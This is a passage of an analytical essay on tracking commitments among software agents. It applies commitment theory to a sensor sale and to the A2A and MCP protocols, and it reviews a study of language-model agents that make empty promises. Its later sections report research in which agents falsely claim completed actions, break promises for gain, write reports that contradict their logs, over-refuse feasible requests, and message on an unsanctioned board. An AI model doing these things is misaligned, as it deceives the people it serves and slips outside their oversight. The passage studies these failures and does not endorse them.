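Someone could object that tracking debts is only bookkeeping. A library can keep a perfect list of overdue books without asking any reader to explain or return one. Likewise, a market could record every broken commitment without anyone acting on them.

Chopra and Singh's definition partly answers the question. A list of parcel movements would only record what happened, but a commitment also establishes who may complain to whom. The hospital had not established this when patients arrived with incomplete tests. The neurosciences staff could see the problem, but the emergency department could deny responsibility for it.

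A right to complain is still worth little if the other party can ignore it, so the best reply is to make the explanation a debt too. The market could require every seller to make this commitment when it joins:

C(S, B, S violates C(S, B, paid, delivered) ∧ B asks why, S gives its reasons)

If S had two days to answer B's question, the log would show whether S had ignored it, and the market could treat silence like any other default. An accountability agreement of the kind Baldoni and colleagues propose would do the same and could also specify what S's answer must contain. The record could therefore support part of the debate phase in the same way that it tracks deliveries.

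But S could discharge this commitment by replying "operational reasons". A template with required fields for the cause and some evidence would make it harder for S to evade the question, though S could still fill it in with a poor excuse. If B decided whether the answer was good enough, a hostile buyer could reject every answer. An arbitrator could decide instead, but would have to weigh the explanation and perhaps ask S further questions, such as why it had not told B about the burst pipe on day 5.

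## What can be judged without knowing an agent's mind, and what cannot?

When S delivers the sensors a day late, the log shows the breach. But B may also want to know whether S has an excuse, how much S is to blame, whether S lied about its stock, whether S will be late again, and whether to buy from S next time. Only some of these questions require asking what S knew or wanted, though people often settle such questions that way.

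| Task | What B needs |
|---|---|
| Finding a breach | The log and the market's rules |
| Excusing it | Usually evidence of outside events, such as a burst pipe |
| Grading blame | The log, for how late and how often; evidence of what S knew, to tell carelessness from intent |
| Detecting deceit | Evidence of what S knew, some of which may come from a pattern of false reports |
| Predicting the next breach | S's past conduct if its situation is stable, and otherwise some idea of its aims |
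| Choosing a partner | Past conduct and guarantees for routine sales; some idea of the partner's aims if the job leaves much open |

### Finding a breach

In Singh's example of the missed ride to the airport, the friend has broken his promise whatever the reason. Singh also specifies that the friend is highly trustworthy and would not have deceived anyone, so we can judge that he broke his promise without criticizing his character.

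Lawyers make a similar distinction. Liability is strict if a court can find against someone without proof that they meant to do wrong or were careless. In English and American law, liability for breach of contract is generally strict, so a seller who delivers late is usually in breach even after taking every reasonable precaution. But to establish theft, the prosecution must prove an intention to deprive the owner of the property. A guest who takes someone else's umbrella believing it is her own is not a thief, although a security camera would record the same movements if she were stealing it.

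A commitment to deliver by day 7 works like an ordinary contract, but a market can also write norms that depend on knowledge. Consider three rules about defective sensors:

- S must not ship defective sensors.
- S must not knowingly ship defective sensors.
- S must test every batch before shipping it.

The first rule is strict and easy to apply once someone has tested the sensors, but it treats a careful seller with one faulty sensor like a seller that never tests anything. The second is fairer to the careful seller, but B can hardly ever prove a violation. The third concerns S's conduct, and S can produce dated test reports to show that it complied. Under English law, providers of many services must likewise use reasonable care and skill but do not guarantee a result.

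### Does a commitment rest on beliefs and goals?

Singh also uses the airport ride to argue with Castelfranchi about what a commitment is. They agree that an agent's behaviour determines whether it keeps a commitment. But according to Singh, Castelfranchi thinks having a commitment depends strongly on a pattern of beliefs, goals and intentions. Singh considers a commitment purely social, and holds that it can exist in public as legitimately as a belief can exist in a mind.

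Castelfranchi criticised this position as close to behaviourism, which tries to explain agents by their observable behaviour alone. Singh replied that his agents act within institutions and have abstract relationships that go beyond their low-level behaviour. For example, an observer who recorded only that $500 moved from one account to another would miss that B had acquired a claim to ten sensors.

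Singh's main objection is the same one he makes to mentalistic semantics, that the traveller would have to investigate the friend's mind to tell whether the friend had broken a promise, or even made one. He adds that there is no point in asking why the friend broke his promise until it is clear that he did.

These arguments show that Castelfranchi's definition would be hard to use among agents that nobody can inspect, but not that it is false. The overbooked airline is a more direct counterexample, because it is committed to all 120 passengers but does not intend to fit them into its 100 seats. Castelfranchi could reply that the airline promises each passenger a seat or compensation, and intends to provide one or the other. But whether it promises this depends on the ticket's published terms, so the reply also relies on the public record.

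Castelfranchi has a better case on why commitments have any effect. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997), he argues that important levels of coordination and cooperation require agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, and that cognition, communication and agreement are not enough for cooperation. An agent that never formed a goal because of a commitment would keep its commitments only by accident. Frank Dignum made a related point in a private comment to Singh, that a creditor expects the debtor's goals and beliefs to be in line with the commitment. Singh accepts this for cooperative debtors, and grants that a commitment is more likely to be effective if a competent debtor has the matching goal.

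Singh's account is therefore better at establishing what S owes, while Castelfranchi's is more useful for explaining why S usually delivers. Even so, cooperation does not always require much shared thinking. In Singh's model of a team, each member commits to the team to support its other members, but they need no joint intentions and may not even know who the others are.

### Excuses and blame

Many excuses concern events that anyone could in principle check. If S blames a burst pipe, it can produce the plumber's invoice. Cranefield and Oren say that one benefit of accountability for the agent that has to answer is the chance to point out such mitigating circumstances.

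An excuse can also appeal to a standard of conduct. Singh describes a paramedic nurse treating a patient who has collapsed with apparent heart failure. If the nurse gives the specified dose of nitrates, he has done the right thing, even if the patient dies or the drug causes other complications. A cardiologist might have to consider more information and risks before giving the same drug. The standard depends on the role, so the hospital can judge the nurse from the symptoms, the dose and his qualifications, without asking how much he cared about the patient.

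Cranefield and Oren cite March and Olsen, who distinguish justifying an action by its consequences from justifying it by its appropriateness. The nurse can argue that he acted appropriately even though the consequences were bad. S could do the same if the market's rules required only that sellers hand parcels to an approved courier two days before the deadline. But if S promised delivery by day 7, a late delivery stays on record as a breach, even though S's good conduct can excuse it.

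Other excuses depend on what the debtor knew. If S sent the parcel to B's old address, the log may show that B's change of address had not yet reached S. If S says that it received the message but overlooked it, B cannot check this unless S can supply records of how its program handled the message.

Blame is harder to grade. Suppose three sellers each deliver ten sensors a day late. One had a burst pipe despite its precautions, another forgot to check its stock, and the third sold B's sensors to someone else for $700 on day 5 and had to order more. B's log may look the same in all three cases, so the market cannot use it to tell bad luck, carelessness and greed apart. The log does show how late a delivery was, how many earlier offences the seller had, and whether the seller warned B.

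A record of the $700 sale would be strong evidence against the third seller. Courts also have to infer intentions from conduct because they cannot observe them. The inference can be wrong, since the seller might have mixed up two orders. The market needs to infer intent only if the sanction depends on it. A refund of $20 a day can apply to all three sellers, while a rule that expels members for bad faith requires judging what the third one knew.

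### Deceit

Singh points out that an airline does not deceive its passengers just by overbooking a flight, since it may have good evidence that enough of them will miss it.

A calculation shows how much depends on that evidence. Suppose passengers miss the flight independently. If each has a one in four chance of missing it, more than 100 of the 120 will turn up on about 1 per cent of flights, and the airline can honestly expect to seat everyone. If the chance is one in six, more than 100 will turn up on nearly half of its flights. An airline that knows this and still tells each passenger that a seat is certain is misleading them. A passenger left at the gate can't tell which kind of airline they are dealing with, but a regulator with figures on missed flights could. The regulator would also need to establish that the airline had seen the figures.

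Another approach is to study signals without asking what the sender believed. In the collection by Chopra and colleagues, Jones and Artikis recommend that designers of agent languages learn from research on animal communication. They quote Searcy and Nowicki, who study why animal signals are reliable or deceitful without trying to determine whether the animals have intentions. The caller's ability to form an intention does not change how a false alarm call harms or benefits the caller and the animals that respond.

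B could study S's stock reports in the same way. An inventory system that is merely slow should err in both directions, sometimes listing sensors that S has just sold and sometimes omitting new arrivals. If all 30 of S's false reports overstated its stock, the errors have consistently helped S attract orders. B would be wise to discount the next report, and the market could charge S for each false one. Bentahar, in the same collection, likewise recommends building incentives for trustworthy behavior into protocols.

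But the pattern does not prove that S lied. S's program might record new arrivals at once and sales only at midnight, which would produce the same bias without anyone intending it. In English law, a person is liable for deceit only if they knew their statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. A market that applied this standard would need evidence from inside S's company, such as a stock count of zero that its program had read just before reporting ten sensors. Most buyers only need to know that S's reports are unreliable.

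### Will S be late again?

Past conduct is often a good substitute for a theory of S's mind. If S has delivered 95 of its last 100 orders on time, B can reasonably expect the next ordinary order to arrive on time. B does not need to know whether S values its customers, fears expulsion or has never thought about being late.

This works only while S's circumstances stay much the same. A new seller has no record, and 100 orders worth $500 each are weak evidence of how S would handle an order worth $50,000. S might be about to leave the market, or might have replaced its program last night. B then has to consider what S has to gain. Singh notes that an agent can reason about another's goals by assuming that it is rational or relying on what it has revealed. B might assume only that S prefers more money to less, and so hold back half the payment until the sensors arrive. B is still modelling S's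 aims, but the model is simple enough to fit almost any seller.

Researchers disagree about how far a theory of commitments should cover such questions. Amit Chopra argues in the collection by Chopra and colleagues that whether an agent fulfils its commitments is a matter of its internal design. In his view, a commitment expresses an expectation, and an agent that fails to meet it is not compliant. Bentahar has misgivings about separating communication from behaviour in this way. He thinks beliefs, desires and intentions still matter when agents decide what to say, and he suggests probabilistic methods and learning to handle uncertainty. Chopra is right that B can identify a breach without predicting it, but a buyer who has to pay in advance also needs to predict whether a breach will occur.

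### How an agent can manage its own goals

Although B cannot inspect S's goals, S can. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, give rules that an agent can use to keep its goals and commitments in line with each other. In their model, goals are private and no agent can inspect another's. These are some of the rules, applied to the sensor sale:

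| Situation | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| S wants $500 and cannot get it alone | S makes B an offer |
| S's offer is open | B adopts the goal of paying |
| B has paid | S adopts the goal of delivering |
| S gives up its goal of earning the $500 before B pays | S cancels the offer |
| B has paid, but S has no goal of delivering | S cancels the commitment and so violates it |

An agent's state is coherent when related goals and commitments match. If B has paid and S has no goal of delivering, S's state is incoherent. Telang and colleagues prove that whenever the agents are in an incoherent state, they will later reach a coherent one. The proof depends on several assumptions:

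- Each agent eventually applies a rule that fits its situation.
- Each agent acts on its goals and commitments, so that none of them stays open forever.
- No agent keeps suspending and resuming one of its main goals without end.
- Debtor and creditor always agree on the state of a commitment, because they send and receive messages at the same moment.

The last assumption removes the problem of crossed messages discussed earlier. The others rule out a seller that postpones delivery forever without cancelling. The result therefore helps someone designing a cooperative agent, but it gives B no guarantee about how a stranger will behave.

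Coherence also differs from honesty, because once B has paid, S can restore coherence either by adopting the goal of delivering or by cancelling the commitment. Telang and colleagues allow cancellation because an agent may be better off breaking a commitment and accepting the sanction. They also do not prove that agents achieve their goals. To do so, they would have to assume that the agents are capable and persistent enough, and that all their goals can be achieved together.

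The airline would have trouble with these rules because the model requires an agent's goals to be consistent. The airline sold 120 tickets for a cabin with 100 seats, so it could not have a matching goal to seat each ticket holder.

The rules show that S can decide what to do about its debts by looking only at its own goals and the public commitments. They help S less in deciding what to offer, because an offer of sensors will bring in $500 only if B wants sensors. Telang and colleagues mention an algorithm by Günay, Winikoff and Yolum that considers the other agent's goals and capabilities, so that the other agent is more likely to accept. S could also advertise to everyone and wait for replies, which doesn't require a model of the other agents.

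### Choosing a partner

Singh describes trust and commitment as duals, in that a debtor commits to a creditor and a truster relies on a trustee. Either can exist without the other. B may have S's commitment to deliver without trusting S to do so, or may trust S to keep B's order secret even though S never promised to. Singh thinks the best results come when the two occur together, because B then has a reason for its trust and relies on the commitment.

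He complains that most computer science research on trust starts with numbers before establishing what they measure. The complaint applies to seller ratings. S's 95 per cent measures punctuality, and B should not read it as a measure of product quality or secrecy. If a market combined all three into one score, B would find it harder to choose a seller for a confidential order.

For routine purchases, B can rely on separate records of this kind and a deposit or a promise of a refund. Fornara and Colombetti, in the collection by Chopra and colleagues, suggest that an institution could circulate agents' reputations to encourage compliance. A seller that could lose future sales then has a reason to deliver, whatever its other goals.

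Records are less useful if B wants to hire a contractor to plan a whole network of sensors. The contractor will have to make many decisions that B did not foresee, and a history of finishing on time does not show whether it will make them in B's interest. Earlier clients' accounts of how the contractor handled gaps in its instructions would be better evidence of its aims, though still indirect.

### Keeping the letter of a commitment

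The same difficulty can arise in an ordinary sale, because no commitment specifies everything. In Singh's example, a merchant commits to supplying a particular make of cello string in return for payment. The merchant can send the newest string in stock, the oldest, or the one closest to hand. Similarly, S could send B ten sensors that have been on a shelf for years and have almost no battery left. If they arrive by day 7, S has discharged its commitment, even though the sensors will soon stop working.

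B could ask for a more detailed commitment, such as one to send the newest sensors in stock, but could not check whether S had complied. Singh adds that S would have to track the age of its stock and organise its warehouse around the promise, and that any new seller would have to build the same system before joining the market.

It is usually better to specify a result that B can test, such as each battery lasting at least a year. But a seller intent on avoiding its obligations may find another gap. S could advertise a very low price to attract attention, then keep its payment page offline until the end of day 5. B could not pay in time, and the record would show an expired offer and no one at fault. The market could close this gap by requiring sellers to keep a means of payment available while an offer is open, but only after someone noticed the trick.

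A more general remedy is to let an arbitrator decide whether a delivery served the purpose of the sale. This need not require knowing what S intended. Suppose B wrote, before S made its offer, that it needed the sensors for a freezer at −20 °C, and S then sent sensors that stop working at 0 °C. The purpose is in the log, so the arbitrator can hold S to it. English and American sales law have similar rules for purposes that the buyer has told the seller about. If B never mentioned the freezer, S can fairly answer that it delivered what B ordered. The arbitrator would have to investigate S's intentions only if B also accused S of choosing those sensors to get rid of stock that S knew B could not use.

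## Can commitments be tracked among agents built on language models?

Commitments follow the same logic whether a language model or a hand-written program sends the messages. With language models, the difficulty is recording the commitments. The protocols that connect these agents track a task's progress but not who owes it to whom, and the agents usually make promises in ordinary prose. Software can extract promises from prose, but it makes mistakes. Agents that run on small models also often promise things they have no means of doing.

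### What an Agent2Agent task records

Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents from different companies, in 2025. Microsoft (2026) describes version 1.0 as the first stable, production-ready version. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, an A2A agent cannot see another agent's tools, memory, model or plans. It sees only a card describing the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through. Agents in an open multi-agent system work under much the same conditions.

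Suppose that in one exchange B's agent is the client, which sends the request, and S's agent is the server, which handles it. S's agent can answer with a task, whose progress B can follow, or with a plain message. In A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, plain messages are for simple interactions that don't need tracking. S's agent could send its offer of ten sensors as a plain message, and A2A would then keep no state for the offer.

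Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists what a task contains: a number, a status with a timestamp, a message history, any outputs, and space for extra data. There is no field for a debtor, creditor, antecedent or deadline. Each message's role indicates only whether the client or the server sent it. The table compares the task states with what B would need to know.

| Task state | Meaning in A2A | What B still does not know |
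|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has acknowledged the task | Whether S has agreed to sell |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | When S must deliver |
| Input or authorization required | The agent is waiting for something from the client | Whether S's deadline moves while it waits |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | Whether the sensors arrived or S only booked a courier |
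| Failed | The task ended with an error | Whether S owed B anything |
| Cancelled | The task ended before completion | Whether S withdrew or B released it |
| Rejected | The agent decided not to do the task | Whether it decided before or after B paid |

The last row matters most. An agent can reject a task at the start, or later if it can't or won't continue. If S declines B's order on day 1, or takes B's money and backs out on day 5, the task ends as "rejected" in both cases, but only the second is a violation. S's agent also reports the status itself, so "completed" is S's own claim that it did the work.

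Once a task has ended, the server accepts no more messages for it. To ask why S backed out, B must start a new task, where it can cite the old task's number. B should also keep its own log, because the server may return fewer past messages than B asks for.

The card can carry a digital signature that protects the agent's description, including its name, skills and address. This can help B establish that it has found S's agent. Tasks and messages have no signature field, so B could not show an arbitrator a signed promise unless the parties had added a signature themselves.

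### What the Model Context Protocol records

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 as the largest since the launch. According to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the revision removes sessions, so each request must carry the information the server needs to handle it. To connect several calls, a server can issue a handle, a reference that the client includes in later calls.

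A handle could tie a payment and a delivery to one offer, as the offer number does in the sensor sale. But whoever builds the server has to provide the handle, and MCP does not specify that a handle refers to an offer or a debt.

The revision also moves tasks out of the core protocol into an optional extension. In the draft extension from Model Context Protocol, a task has five possible states: working, input required, completed, cancelled and failed. The server decides for each request whether to create a task, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. "Completed" is weaker here than in A2A, because a tool call that returns an error still counts as completed, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. If S's agent tried to book a courier and the booking tool returned an error, the task could end as "completed" even though no courier was booked.

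If a lost connection cuts off the response to a request, the client has to send the request again with a new number. B's log could then contain two orders for a purchase that B meant to make once. If the server processed both, only a shared order number would show a reader of the log that the second was a repetition.

The revision describes how to pass trace identifiers between systems so an operator can follow one request through several servers. This supports what Chopra and Singh call traceability. It can help establish which program booked the courier, but not whether B has standing to complain about it.

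### Messages that are well-formed but ambiguous

Similar gaps exist in other protocols. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) compares 18 of them on three levels: delivering messages, giving them a shared format, and making sure the agents mean the same thing. Most do well on the first two levels but offer little support for clarifying requests, aligning context or verifying results. For example, two agents can exchange a well-formed request to book a flight to Springfield without either checking which Springfield the other has in mind. Developers have to handle such problems in prompts or in code written for one application.

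In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) classify nine protocols by counterparty, payload, interaction state, discovery and format flexibility. None of these five dimensions concerns what the parties owe each other, and Sander and colleagues identify policy enforcement as an open research problem. They also cite Li and colleagues, who compare today's variety of protocols to the early "protocol wars" of computer networking and call for a unified framework. A common format would make logs easier to combine, but S and B could still disagree about whether a quote was an offer.

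Yuan and colleagues want protocols to move towards shared understanding, and they draw on a theory in which communication depends on mutual belief. Commitments require less, because S and B do not need to know that they understand an offer the same way if both have accepted a rule about what it commits S to. A built-in way to ask for clarification would still be useful, because B could ask "Is this a firm offer?" and record the answer.

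### Finding a promise in prose

Suppose S's agent writes, "No problem, we'll have ten of those with you by Friday once the payment clears." A program that records commitments has to identify S as the debtor, B as the creditor, the payment as the antecedent and the delivery as the consequent. It must also work out which date "Friday" refers to and find the price and the type of sensor in earlier messages. If the agent had written, "We usually get those out by Friday", it might only have been describing S's normal service.

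A program can miss a promise, which leaves B with no record of what S owes, or find one that S never made, in which case S may face an unfair complaint. Even when it correctly detects a promise, it can record the wrong date or condition.

*Empty Commitments* tests software that detects promises made by language models. The detector, which is also a language model, reads a user's message and the agent's reply, including any tool calls. For each promise, it extracts the action, who will perform it, and what should trigger it. It ignores statements of ability such as "I can set reminders", remarks about what the agent is doing now, and promises in text that the agent drafts for the user to send.

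The researchers tested the detector on 300 utterances from DailyDialog, a collection of conversations in which people had labelled the commissives. The detector found only 20 per cent of the labelled commissives, and 67 per cent of the utterances it flagged were labelled as such. The researchers had expected poor agreement because DailyDialog also counts accepting or declining an offer, and actions within the conversation. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from different definitions, so a market would need to define a promise before measuring how well a program finds one.

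### Promises that an agent cannot keep

*Empty Commitments* is mainly about promises that nothing in an agent's tools or software can carry out. For example, a chatbot without a scheduler may write "I'll remind you tomorrow", although it will not run again until the user sends another message. The promise is empty when the chatbot makes it, so a checker does not have to wait until tomorrow to detect the problem.

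In Singh's account, such a promise could still create a commitment, which the debtor would later violate. But the chatbot also fails to meet the practical commitment described earlier, to promise only what it can deliver. The checker can establish this by looking at which tools the chatbot has, without determining whether the model believed the promise.

The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for some later action, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". They tested four small models with freely available weights: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. These have 8 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A reply fails if it contains an empty promise, claims an action that no tool performed, or makes a feasible promise without calling the tool needed to keep it.

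The table gives the average failure rates when the models acted as general assistants and were not told what they could do between messages.

| Tools | Replies that fail |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to send tickets to a human team | 23.7% |

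When the models had no tools, 37.2 per cent of their replies contained an empty promise and 8.7 per cent falsely claimed to have done something. Another 41.2 per cent declined the request or told users how to do the task themselves. The models could therefore recognise impossible requests, but not consistently.

Each tool removed only the failures it addressed. A scheduler almost eliminated promises that failed because the agent would not be running at the right time, but the models still promised to send emails they had no way to send. The failure rate also depended on the kind of request. With no tools, it was 82 per cent for replies to requests to remember something for a later conversation and about 19 per cent for replies to requests to monitor an event.

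Even with a scheduler available, the models made 7.6 per cent of the relevant promises without calling it, excluding replies that were mainly requests for missing details, such as the time of a reminder. Llama used its tools most readily, but it was also among the models that made the most scheduler promises without a call.

The researchers also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI. It failed in 4.4 per cent of replies when it had no tools. In all 5,860 of its responses, it never falsely claimed to have completed an action. It mostly declined what it couldn't do. With a scheduler, it often asked a question before acting, and it left 1.2 per cent of the relevant promises without a tool call.

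GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge for the whole study, so it graded its own replies, and it ran with different settings from the small models. The difference between 45.9 and 4.4 per cent is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but the study does not show exactly how large the improvement is or whether model size caused it.

### How reliable is the checker?

Two people independently labelled a sample of 300 replies from the small models. They almost always agreed on the 100 replies that both of them labelled. The table shows how well the checker matched their labels. Precision is the share of replies flagged by the checker that people also flagged, and recall is the share of replies flagged by people that the checker also flagged.

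| What the checker looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that contains a commitment | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| A reply that fails | 0.69 | 0.92 |

At the rates in the first row, if 1,000 replies contained a commitment, the checker would miss 310 of them and wrongly flag about 44 replies that contained none. The researchers point out that missed commitments can only lower their reported failure rates. In a record of debts, however, a missed commitment is a serious error because the creditor may have no entry to rely on. The checker was also less accurate at marking the exact words of a promise than at deciding whether a reply contained one.

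The second row affects the headline result because the checker tended to label a reply as an empty promise when people saw an honest refusal or a question. After counting all such disagreements as non-failures, the researchers still estimate that at least 31.5 per cent of replies failed with no tools.

The checker did much worse on ordinary chat. The researchers ran it on 49,368 replies from 2023 and 2024, when the chatbots had no tools, and asked a person to check 49 of the cases it flagged as empty promises. Only 7 were actually empty promises. Most of the others were promises inside stories, emails or other text the user had requested, or descriptions of what the chatbot was about to do in the same reply.

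Business messages contain fewer stories, but they often quote or forward other people's promises. If S's agent forwards K's message "We'll be there by noon", the program must attribute the promise to K. A program that scores well on short requests for reminders may still fail to do this in a long negotiation.

### Three ways to reduce empty promises

The researchers tried three fixes. The first adds a few facts to the model's instructions, for example that it runs only when the user sends a message. The second, a "capability card", adds instructions to call the right tool at once and never to promise an action the model has not arranged. The third runs the checker on each reply and has the model rewrite any that fail, without making new tool calls.

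The table gives the changes in percentage points for the small models. An over-refusal is a reply that declines a request the agent could have fulfilled.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler available | Over-refusals, scheduler available |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add a capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

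Stating the facts helps when the agent can't act later, but it doesn't make the agent use a scheduler. The card prevents more failures but also causes more unnecessary refusals. Rewriting gives the best results here, although the checker has to examine every reply. Rewriting can remove a promise to set a reminder, but it doesn't set the reminder.

A seller could use the third method to stop its agent from sending offers it cannot fulfil, but the study does not establish how well that would work in trade. The requests were all in English, each test covered one turn, and the tools only simulated their effects. The checker also tested only whether the agent called the right tool, so a reminder for 9 pm could count as keeping a promise to remind the user at 9 am.

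More than half of the requests came from templates, and these requests failed more often than the others. Requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands still failed in 26.2 per cent of replies given without tools, across the general-assistant and customer-support roles combined.

The promises were all made to users, not to other agents. The main figures also leave out offers and promises that depend on the user's next message, such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it." S's offer to deliver if B pays has a similar form. The 45.9 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often sellers' agents would make empty offers.

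### Promises that an agent could have kept

*Empty Commitments* also summarises research on agents that could have done what they promised but did not. In *Cheap talk, empty promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models in strategic settings easily broke public promises out of self-interest. In *The compliance gap*, Shin (2026) studied agents that accepted an instruction about how to carry out a task and then violated it in the same turn. Other researchers found agents that claimed to have finished work they had not done, or wrote reports that differed from the logs of their actions.

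These failures need different kinds of evidence. The table applies them to the sensor sale.

| Failure | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Empty promise | S's agent promises to email a certificate but has no email tool | A list of its tools |
| False claim | It writes "I've booked the courier" without doing so | Its tool calls |
| Accepted instruction not followed | It agrees to have all ten sensors tested but orders a test of only one | Its tool calls and the test reports |
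| Promise broken for gain | It sells B's sensors to a higher bidder | The promise, the missed deadline, and the other sale if motive matters |

B can detect the missed deadline in the last row from its own log. For the first three rows, the quickest evidence is inside S's system, which B cannot inspect through A2A. Whoever runs S's agent can use a checker like the one in the study, but B would have to trust the result or ask an independent auditor to run the checker. Wooldridge's method for verifying programs had the same limitation, though a list of tools is much easier to inspect than a program's beliefs.

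Shin's work is particularly relevant to commitments about how an agent does something. B can test whether the ten sensors work when they arrive, but if S's agent also agreed to keep B's order separate from other customers' orders, B may never know whether the agent did so. B should therefore ask for results it can test, or for evidence from someone other than S's agent.

Shi and colleagues' finding is less of a problem for the record itself, which does not depend on motives. But it counts against assuming that a language model will keep a commitment just because it has expressed one clearly, so B still has reason to hold back part of the payment or demand a guarantee.

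All of this evidence depends on observing the channels the agents use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, which a log of approved channels would not cover.

### Is the model, the deployer or the principal responsible?

Suppose S rents its sales agent from a software company, which built it on another company's language model. The agent promises to email B a certificate, but it can't because the software company never gave it an email tool. The language model generated the promise, and the agent was acting for S.

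Both the model and the deployment affect how often promises fail. In *Empty Commitments*, Qwen3.5 failed in 35.5 per cent of replies and Ministral 3 in 59.7 per cent when they had no tools and no information about their situation. Adding a scheduler to the basic tools cut the average failure rate across the same four models from 32.8 to 14.8 per cent. A failed promise therefore does not by itself show whether the model or the deployment needs fixing.

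B should not have to answer that question before it complains. Its record should name S, the principal, as the debtor:

C(S, B, paid, certificate sent)

S can then use its contracts with the other two companies to seek an explanation or compensation, as it would if K lost a parcel. To help with this, S should record which model version, instructions and tools were in use when the agent made the promise.

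The law often supports holding the principal responsible. Liu cites American statutes that treat an electronic agent as a tool of the person using it and attribute contracts formed through it to the person to be bound. A 2024 model law from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law likewise attributes the acts of automated systems to a person. Liu adds that the facts can be in dispute even when the rules are clear, because several companies may have contributed to one act. A good log helps mainly to establish those facts.

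The principal also lasts longer than the agent. S may replace its model between the offer on day 1 and the deadline on day 7, or the agent may shut down once the conversation ends. If the record named only the agent, B would have a claim against something that no longer existed.

The meaning of some promises depends on who the principal is. When the models had no tools, 27.3 per cent of their promises in the customer-support role were on behalf of other people, such as "A colleague will call you back", compared with 1.3 per cent in the general role. The agent could not commit the colleague, but a company can commit to having someone call. Without a ticket, though, the company may not know that it has promised anything. When the models could send tickets to a human team, this type of failure disappeared.

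A2A's agent card can name the organisation that provides the agent, but that might be the software company rather than S, so the card does not establish who the principal is. A market would need a separate field for the party that the agent can bind, and proof that this party had agreed.

It would also need limits on what the agent can promise. A model might offer B a discount that S never approved, and S might then deny the offer was valid. The market could hold S responsible for everything its agent sends, which would protect buyers and give S a reason to supervise the agent. Alternatively, it could publish the agent's limits, so that an offer above or below a certain price would not bind S. Buyers would then have to check the limits before relying on an offer.

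In Liu's Civilization Framework, the limit on an agent's authority depends on which records it can access, and signed credentials communicate that limit to other parties. This ties authority to something a system can control, but access and authority are not the same. For example, S's agent may need to read the whole price list without having permission to change any prices.

### Putting commitments back into the messages

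The simplest solution is to stop relying on prose for the parts that create a debt. A2A lets an agent attach structured data to its messages and declare extensions to the protocol, including extensions that every client must understand and comply with. A market could use these features to require an offer form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Offer number | 17 |
| Debtor | S |
| Creditor | B |
| Antecedent | B pays $500 by the end of day 5 |
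| Consequent | Ten sensors reach B within three days of payment |
| Rules | Market M |
| Signature | S |

The agents could negotiate in prose and use the form only for the final terms. A system such as Azorus could then work out the consequences from the form's fields. This would apply existing methods in a new way, and the studies of language models described above do not test it.

The form would make detection much easier, but S's agent could still promise next-day delivery in prose and enter three days in the form. If only the form counts, a buyer who relied on the prose gets less than S promised. If both count, the market must again interpret free text. A sensible compromise would be to run a detector on the conversation and, before B pays, ask both parties about any promise missing from the form. The detector could still miss a promise, but a false alarm would only lead to a short question.

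Liu's framework takes confirmation further by requiring both sides to sign judgments that change a commitment's state. An agent therefore could not close its commitment just by claiming that it had delivered the sensors. Liu also extends the framework from people to companies by replacing the person with a legal entity such as S.

Liu's measurements address a different problem, which is whether an AI model gives too much weight to the first information it receives. In an experiment with one frontier model, 53 questions and 1,908 trials, the model sometimes received an incorrect answer from another source. When the incorrect answer came first and the model could not verify it, the model adopted it in 54.2 per cent of cases. With full means of verification, it did so in 4.2 per cent. When the model recorded its own answer before receiving the incorrect one, and again could not verify it, it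 adopted the incorrect answer in 31.6 per cent of cases.

Liu reports all these results as exploratory, because the experiment failed a planned check on the model's use of tools. The prompts for the early and late answers also differed in length, which may explain part of the difference between the answers. The experiment did not involve commitments, two ledgers or a dispute, so it does not show that the framework can track what agents owe each other.

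The experiment suggests a precaution for B, which could have its agent check the depot's record and write down what it finds before reading S's claim that the sensors have arrived. An agent that reads the claim first may be more likely to accept it when it is false. Giving the agent access to the record may matter more than the order, since the ability to verify made the largest difference in the experiment.
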